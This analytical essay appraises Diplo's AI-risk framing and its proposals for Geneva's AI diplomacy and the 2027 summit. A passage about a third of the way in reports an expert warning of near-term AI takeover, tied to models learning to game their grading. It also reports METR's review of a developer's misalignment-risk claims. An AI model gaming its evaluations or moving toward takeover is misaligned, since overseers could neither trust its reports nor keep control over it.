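Kurbalija sorts AI's risks into three classes. In November 2023, a week after governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit, he ordered them by time. Short-term risks included lost jobs, fake videos, cheating in schools and new cyberattacks. The main mid-term risk was that a few companies would control AI knowledge and, through it, business and politics, perhaps within five to ten years. Long-term risks were threats to humanity's survival. He later renamed the classes existing, exclusion and existential (or extinction) risks.

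Kurbalija complained that the declaration focused on long-term risks, mentioned short-term ones only in passing and left out medium-term ones, such as the concentration of power. This omission mattered most to him, and his objection was reasonable. Concentrated power is easy to overlook because it causes no single disaster and the companies that benefit from it often take part in the discussions.

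Kurbalija puts present harms first partly because people already understand most of them and governments have tools for dealing with them. Talk of superintelligence can also distract from these harms, he said in January 2026, like a toy waved at a crying baby. He also found it odd that company leaders warned politicians about a technology they kept funding, and said at the IGF that they should stop investing in it if it was so dangerous.

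None of these reasons shows that the distant risk is small. The point about company leaders casts doubt on their sincerity, but many people who share the worry have no company to promote. In 2023, Kurbalija himself called for addressing all three classes, and suggested borrowing scenario planning and the precautionary principle from climate policy. By 2026 he was content to keep extinction "on the radar".

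Diplo tracks the balance among the three classes by using AI to count media mentions and analyse policy documents. In January 2025 Kurbalija showed the circle for extinction shrinking since 2023 and the one for existing risks growing. This method is a decent measure of what people are talking about, but it can't show that the danger itself has shrunk.

Kurbalija's ordering of AI risks by time, which puts extinction last, has aged badly. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark that month in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.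 Christiano's three years end in 2029, within the period Kurbalija gave in 2023 for the mid-term risk of monopoly. This is one expert's judgement and he may be wrong, but a government can no longer put extinction last simply because it is furthest away.

Better evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This gives Kurbalija some support, but METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident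 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Kurbalija's order of priorities may therefore have been right for mid-2026, but for a reason that weakens as models improve. That reason also undermines his case against regulating capabilities. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, a regulator needs to know when those limits no longer hold, and rules about uses won't provide that information.

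### Extinction talk and public distrust

In its text on the Geneva summit, Diplo also argues that the media amplified an "AI doomer narrative" about extinction in 2023 and 2024, and that this was one reason for low public trust in AI, especially in the United States. It cites a 2024 Ipsos survey that found excitement about AI in Asia and nervousness in developed countries. In the January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija said that in the latest Ipsos survey, 38% of Americans were enthusiastic about AI, compared with, he thought, about 80% of people in China. He said the low American figure had several causes, "including the doomsday scenarios".

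The survey shows people's attitudes but not what caused them. Americans could also be nervous because they fear for their jobs, dislike deepfakes or remember what social media companies did with their data, which Kurbalija would all count as existing risks. The warnings of 2023 were also world news, so to explain why Americans and Chinese people reacted so differently, Diplo would have to show that Americans heard more of the warnings or found them more convincing.

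Pollsters could get better evidence by comparing the same people's answers before and after the extinction warnings of May 2023, or by asking nervous respondents what they are nervous about. Researchers could also show an extinction warning to half of a group and see whether their trust fell. Kurbalija's milder claim, that doomsday talk is one of several causes of distrust, may well be true. But a warning can lower trust and still be correct. METR's review gives the public some reason to be wary, and Diplo itself advises "trust but verify" for the summit.

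### Two forecasts from January 2026

Kurbalija's confidence in small models rested partly on a forecast. In the January 2026 webinar he said that large language models were "hitting the platform", evidently meaning a plateau, and that adding more Nvidia chips wouldn't produce better answers. He spoke of an "AI Pareto paradox", in which 80% of the investment goes into technology such as hardware for marginal gains, while knowledge, skills and organisation get too little. He also predicted that the critical developments of 2026 would be AI becoming a commodity, bottom-up AI and open-source AI, rather than AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

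The Remote Labor Index is a good test of the first forecast. Researchers give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best rate thirteen months earlier. Kurbalija made his forecast near the start of that period.

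The models kept improving. He could still argue that the gains came from better training and software rather than extra chips, since the index doesn't separate the two. But he was wrong to say that the technology was "not getting substantively better".

His forecast about agents is harder to score, because he never defined "critical". His main reason was that organisations change slowly. Companies weren't making full use of the AI they already had, and AI developers were setting up consultancies to find out why. That reason may still hold, because an index of what agents can do doesn't measure how many offices use them. But his forecast missed the main change in the technology, which is that agents went from completing one project in 40 to completing two in five, enough to compete for work.

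The same results count against his idea that AI is becoming a commodity that people buy without caring much about the brand. In Anthropic's table, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, roughly half the score of Fable 5.2, so for difficult work it matters a great deal which model a customer can get.

### What is left of the case for small models

Small open models have not caught up with the best ones, because the best ones have kept improving. A ministry that builds its own AI therefore gives up more than the very little it would have given up if progress had levelled off. Diplo concedes that Apertus, a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, doesn't compete with the leading American and Chinese models, but considers it sufficient for practical work in universities, business and government. That is probably true for finding a passage in an archive or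 summarising a speech. It is less likely to be true for a long piece of analysis, especially if the other side in a negotiation is using the best model available.

Kurbalija also argued for staying small by analysing his own writing. He found a vocabulary of three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing an issue, and asked why anyone like him would need an enormous AI platform. But vocabulary is a poor guide to how difficult someone's work is. Two diplomats who use the same few thousand words can differ greatly in how quickly they spot a trap in a draft treaty.

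Kurbalija's advice to poorer countries holds up better. He said that if he were prime minister of imaginary Ruritania, he would put money into schools, local knowledge and open-source platforms, and would not worry that the country had no large language model of its own. Schools and archives are worth funding whether or not models improve. But the idea that a country loses little by adopting AI slowly no longer holds.

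The worry about who controls knowledge doesn't depend on the forecast, and it becomes more pressing as AI improves, because a better model gives officials more reason to hand over their files and makes the company harder to leave. Kurbalija's fallback of being able to switch platforms looks like the practical answer. An institution can keep its documents, comments and search index on its own servers and rent whichever model is best at the time. It would still be sending passages to an outside company, so it would need a local model for secret cables and a careful contract for the rest.

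Diplo already works partly this way. In January 2026, Kurbalija estimated that close to 500 connections linked its software to outside AI services, and he called them a huge vulnerability. He was thinking of attackers, but a supplier could also do damage by raising its prices or withdrawing its service.

Kurbalija's argument about concentration of power also holds without the forecast. He said in the same webinar that the main issue was whether "people who own and develop AI" would rule others, not whether AI would. Companies have more of that power now that their agents can do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects, up from one in forty. A ministry's own server protects its files but does little about the companies' lead. The competition law he recommended in 2023 addresses that lead more directly.

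## What part the project plays in Geneva's AI diplomacy

Diplo makes these arguments from an office in the World Meteorological Organization's building in Geneva, close to many of the diplomats it wants to persuade. No single body governs AI, but several organizations in the city govern parts of it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, sets technical standards. The International Labour Organization deals with work, the World Intellectual Property Organization with patents and copyright, and the World Health Organization with medicine. States also meet in Geneva to negotiate about autonomous weapons.

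The ITU runs the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. In July 2025 the summit included talks on governance, which the ITU organised with 53 UN bodies, according to Al Mesmar and Bouverot's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). Weeks later, the UN General Assembly created its own dialogue and scheduled the first session alongside AI for Good, in a clause quoted in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Geneva probably got that session partly because many of the participants would be coming anyway.

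### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member, and companies, researchers and campaigners can also take part. The General Assembly set it up by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, so that participants could exchange good practices and look for common approaches. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026.

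Before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This favours Diplo, whose main business is capacity-building.

Published attendance figures differ. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. The civil society project CADE gives the same number, and more than 3,000 participants, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A speaker at the UN's opening press event mentioned more than 4,000 participants. The EU's diplomatic service reported over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections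 on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the lowest count, 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Some of these counts may include people who only registered or who came for neighbouring events. The figure of 163 countries is the safest, since the UN published it after the meeting.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to these points, which do not commit them to anything.

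In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the Dialogue because the UN has no authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments, the United States took little or no part, and the sessions largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. They still value the Dialogue for including countries that richer ones had ignored. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

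### What Diplo does around the meetings

Through the GIP, Diplo holds regular briefings for diplomats at Geneva's permanent missions, which are countries' embassies to the UN. On 19 March 2026, Sorina Teleanu led an invitation-only briefing on which Geneva bodies work on AI and what each does, according to Diplo's *Tech attache briefing* (2026). Diplo also hosts a lunch on the first Tuesday of each month, covering the coming summit, AI governance and new technology.

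A Digital Watch page collects news and documents about the 2027 summit, along with AI-generated reports from the previous one, in New Delhi. Diplo and the GIP also had a stand at the 2026 forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in the same week as the Dialogue. Diplo is offering its AI Apprenticeship as preparation for the summit. By February 2026, more than 100 people had taken the course in 18 months.

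Like Switzerland, the United States has paid for such work. In 2023 and 2024 its mission in Geneva supported a Diplo series that explained AI, quantum computing and other technologies to small missions, according to Digital Watch.

### A mission with three diplomats

Small missions have an obvious use for these services. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (2025), Foloppe's master's thesis at the Geneva Graduate Institute, draws on interviews with diplomats from six small missions and with three experts, one of them from Diplo. The diplomats said their meetings clash, so they tend to skip the technical ones and swap notes with colleagues from other small missions. Larger delegations sometimes forget to ask for their opinion. Because of time differences, officials in Barbados can't help with a morning negotiation in Geneva, nor can officials in Nauru help with an afternoon one.

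The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists two sessions from 13:00 to 15:00 UTC on 6 July 2026, one on AI's opportunities and one on AI divides. A mission with three diplomats might have one at a trade meeting and another at a health meeting that afternoon, so the third would have to choose between the sessions. If her government wanted cheaper computing power, she might go to the one on divides. She would then miss the discussion if a large country used the other session to propose a fund for AI in minority languages and ask for partners by Friday.

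Diplo has been developing the Geneva AI Attaché, which is meant to prepare agendas, gather background, draft statements and report on meetings for small missions. Similar software could transcribe two sessions, compare them with a list of a mission's interests, and send a diplomat the relevant passage within the hour. She could then call the delegation concerned and write to her capital that evening.

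If the alert attributes the proposal to the wrong country and she doesn't spend ten minutes checking the passage against the recording, her minister may thank an ally for an offer it never made. One of Foloppe's interviewees advised against using AI to summarise an unfamiliar subject because a diplomat commits a country and must not make even the slightest error. But small missions need the most help with unfamiliar subjects.

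A missing alert is worse, because she has no reason to look for it. She may also have stopped asking her neighbours what happened in the other room. As a precaution, the software could list every session it covered, including those where it found nothing relevant, so that she could see the gaps and ask a colleague about them.

Human editors also make mistakes. In February 2026, Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) announced that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons would meet from 2 to 6 March, but also said the talks would last ten days. The ten days may include a later session, but a three-person mission needs to know whether to free up one week or two. Diplo's invitation to its AI lunch on 3 March 2026 gave the year as 2025.

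Even a perfect alert helps only if somebody can act on it. *Strained missions*, a study of the autonomous weapons talks, found that small states' diplomats also struggle because their governments at home are too small to deal with emerging issues. Large delegations can use AI too, and seven of Foloppe's nine interviewees thought it would not reduce imbalances of power at the negotiating table. The interviewee from Diplo warned that it could reinforce them. The sample is small, but the reasoning is sound, because a small mission can gain a lot from AI and still fall further behind a mission with fifty diplomats and better software.

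### Ten proposals for the 2027 summit

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is part of a series that governments began at Bletchley Park in 2023, outside the UN. In February 2026, a week after Switzerland secured the summit, Diplo published ten proposals for it. They centre on what Diplo calls the "Swiss AI Trinity" of innovation, inclusive governance and subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect.

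On innovation, Diplo's main example is Apertus, the Swiss open model. Its developers have released both its weights and its training data, while many companies call a model open after releasing only the weights. A ministry can use the weights to run the model on its own computers, and outsiders can check the data to see which languages and sources went into it. Apertus is also designed for many languages, which suits both Switzerland and the UN.

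In September 2025 the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace helped organise a three-day hackathon to build tools with Apertus for international organisations like those in Geneva, according to the foundation's *2025 Annual Review and 2026 Outlook*. The UN refugee agency was among the partners.

Diplo expects the next wave of innovation to come from labelling data, building knowledge graphs and bringing reinforcement learning into teaching. In reinforcement learning, a system improves through feedback on its attempts. Diplo may be right, but it already labels data and builds knowledge graphs. The text advises Switzerland but also promotes Diplo's own work, as several of the ten proposals end with a Diplo method or product, including the apprenticeship and fAIcon, a spin-off that reports on events.

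Diplo wants existing institutions to apply existing rules to AI, and asks why states would create new structures when they could reform the UN. It points out that the ITU's purpose has survived since 1865, when the organisation spared telegraph operators from retyping messages at every border. It also argues that institutions preserve knowledge, and that the American government lost much unwritten knowledge when its DOGE programme hurriedly dismissed officials. These are good reasons to keep the UN agencies, but they also make it harder to justify a summit that governments hold outside the UN.

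Diplo also recommends that the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI learn from the Geneva-based Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Diplo mistakenly calls the IPCC the "International" panel, which obscures the main difference between the two bodies. Governments are the IPCC's members and approve its summaries line by line, which gives the findings political weight but takes time. The AI panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. They could learn from the IPCC how to explain uncertainty to diplomats, but its approval process would be too slow for AI.

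According to the ITU, the panel warned in its preliminary report that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This also makes Diplo's view of governance harder to defend, because if the panel is right, applying the old rules more firmly won't be enough.

Diplo's best proposal is to use AI to trace each contribution to a public consultation, so that people can see whether their ideas reached the final text. The Dialogue could use this now. Aneja and Gupta found it unclear how the organisers would use the submitted suggestions, and Diplo has the tools to compare 1,500 submissions with a short summary. Diplo would need to publish the links between the submissions and the summary, which it didn't do for its own AI-generated drafts of the Global Digital Compact.

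Diplo bases its idea of subsidiarity on the Swiss practice of leaving education and much else to the cantons. It wants AI to develop where people create knowledge, in farming and tourism as much as in universities, and compares local knowledge to the soil that gives a wine its character. Similarly, it treats sovereignty as a country's control over its data and knowledge while it stays connected to others. The case for such control has grown stronger since February. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), from C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, cites American export controls on frontier models as a shock that made dependence "concrete and urgent". A country that loses access to an American model could still run Apertus.

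But "as close as possible" can still be far from local. A canton can decide how its schools use AI, but it can't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who helps lead Switzerland's preparations, compares AI to engines, which countries govern through thousands of norms. They harmonise the rules for aeroplanes more than those for cars, because people mostly use cars locally. Diplo's principle suits AI that can be governed locally, but Diplo also needs one for AI that requires more harmonised rules.

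Diplo also draws on Geneva's intellectual history, which Kurbalija calls "EspriTech de Genève". Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein*, a warning against science without responsibility, beside the lake. Borges wrote about a library too large for anyone to use, and Diplo sees Saussure's linguistics as a foundation for language software. Kurbalija said in an interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Kurbalija*, that AI is not exactly Frankenstein but could become so without proper governance.

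These references suit an opening speech, but they don't help anyone choose between policies. Diplo is also mistaken in writing that Rousseau grounded sovereignty in the individual. He placed it in the people as a body. That idea is more useful for the summit, because the hard questions about AI are about what people should decide together.

### What Switzerland and others want

The Swiss government set the direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027 in August 2026. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Diplo's proposals on innovation and trust fit easily under these headings, which are broad enough to cover almost anyone's proposals, but subsidiarity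 is not among the priorities.

In April 2026, the conference organiser GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace sent the government the results of a roundtable with 42 participants and an online call that drew 55 submissions. Their paper, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), shares a lot with Diplo's text, including subsidiarity, Apertus and a preference for low hype, but is more specific about what the summit should produce. Its 15 recommendations include a toolkit for deploying AI safely, a follow-up mechanism agreed before the summit starts, and certified computing power for sensitive work, which Switzerland lacks. Without it, a hospital that wanted to run Apertus on patient records in Switzerland might have nowhere suitable to do so.

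The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights and technology, held an online workshop on 6 May with a university centre in Delhi and the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. More than 65 people attended. The Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that every regional group put human rights first. Participants also wanted travel funding, visa help, and a public register of the summit's commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each.

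The register is the most useful of these ideas, because it would let anyone check a year later who had kept their word. Diplo complains that "AI must serve humanity" is becoming an empty phrase and asks the summit to give it concrete meaning. The workshop's proposals would do more towards that than Diplo's appeal to centuries of Swiss experience. But the workshop hasn't obviously won its main point either, since Switzerland's two priorities don't mention human rights.

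### How much influence Diplo has

Diplo is clearly present in Geneva's AI diplomacy, and official texts credit it with providing services. Schneider told the New Delhi summit that Switzerland would help people, particularly "less resourced communities", navigate the many AI forums with the help of its "long standing partners" Diplo and the GIP. *Geneva to host 2027 World Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the regional economic promotion agency GGBA, also names both for training and policy dialogue. Schneider's remark is the stronger evidence because he speaks for an organiser of the summit and describes a specific job. That job is guiding people through the forums, which is different from deciding what happens in them.

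No official text found so far credits Diplo with changing a decision about the Dialogue or the summit. The Federal Council's August announcement doesn't mention Diplo. The government gave overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN.

Similarities to Diplo's proposals are weak evidence of its influence. Schneider was already promising to build on existing forums on 20 February, before Diplo published its ten proposals. *Break the silos, Bridge the gap*, from the Swiss think tank foraus, had made a similar case for working through Geneva's agencies. Contributors to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace also praised subsidiarity and Apertus, though nobody from Diplo appears on the participant lists. Some of them may have read Diplo's text, but people who work on Swiss policy already know about subsidiarity. A phrase peculiar to Diplo, such as "exclusion risks",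 would be stronger evidence if it appeared in the summit's final declaration.

Private advice leaves few records, so Diplo may have more influence than the documents show. It may also matter more to small missions than to the Swiss government. A diplomat who learns who does what from Diplo's briefing and follows the meetings through its reports will tend to notice what Diplo considers important.

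### Reporting on a partner's summit

OFCOM and the Swiss foreign ministry form the summit's organising team, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Together with the Canton of Geneva, they support the GIP, a Swiss government initiative that Diplo runs. Diplo also reports on the summit, trains people to take part in it and advises Switzerland on what to do with it. Each of these jobs is reasonable, and a small organisation gains from combining them. But Diplo's independence is important, because depending on the organisers gives it a reason to be gentle with them in its reporting.

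Digital Watch's coverage of the summit has been mixed so far. *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* gives a fair account of the consultation by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, although their proposals compete with Diplo's. *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* is less careful. It condenses Diplo's ten proposals into a news article and presents them as Swiss thinking, with a section on Diplo's role only near the end. A diplomat who read it quickly could easily have reported Diplo's proposals to her capital as Swiss policy. The article appeared on 26 February, six days after Schneider said that Switzerland had not yet decided on the summit's focus.

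The Federal Council has promised that sponsors' money won't influence the summit's agenda. That promise doesn't address Diplo's difficulty, which comes from the public money that goes to the GIP. Diplo could reduce the difficulty considerably by stating the connection in each article on the summit and labelling its own proposals as its own. Readers will have a better test after June 2027, when they can compare its reporting on Geneva with its reporting on New Delhi. In the newsletter that carried the ten proposals, Digital Watch also recommended an analysis of how India's summit had "promised inclusion but exposed fractures".
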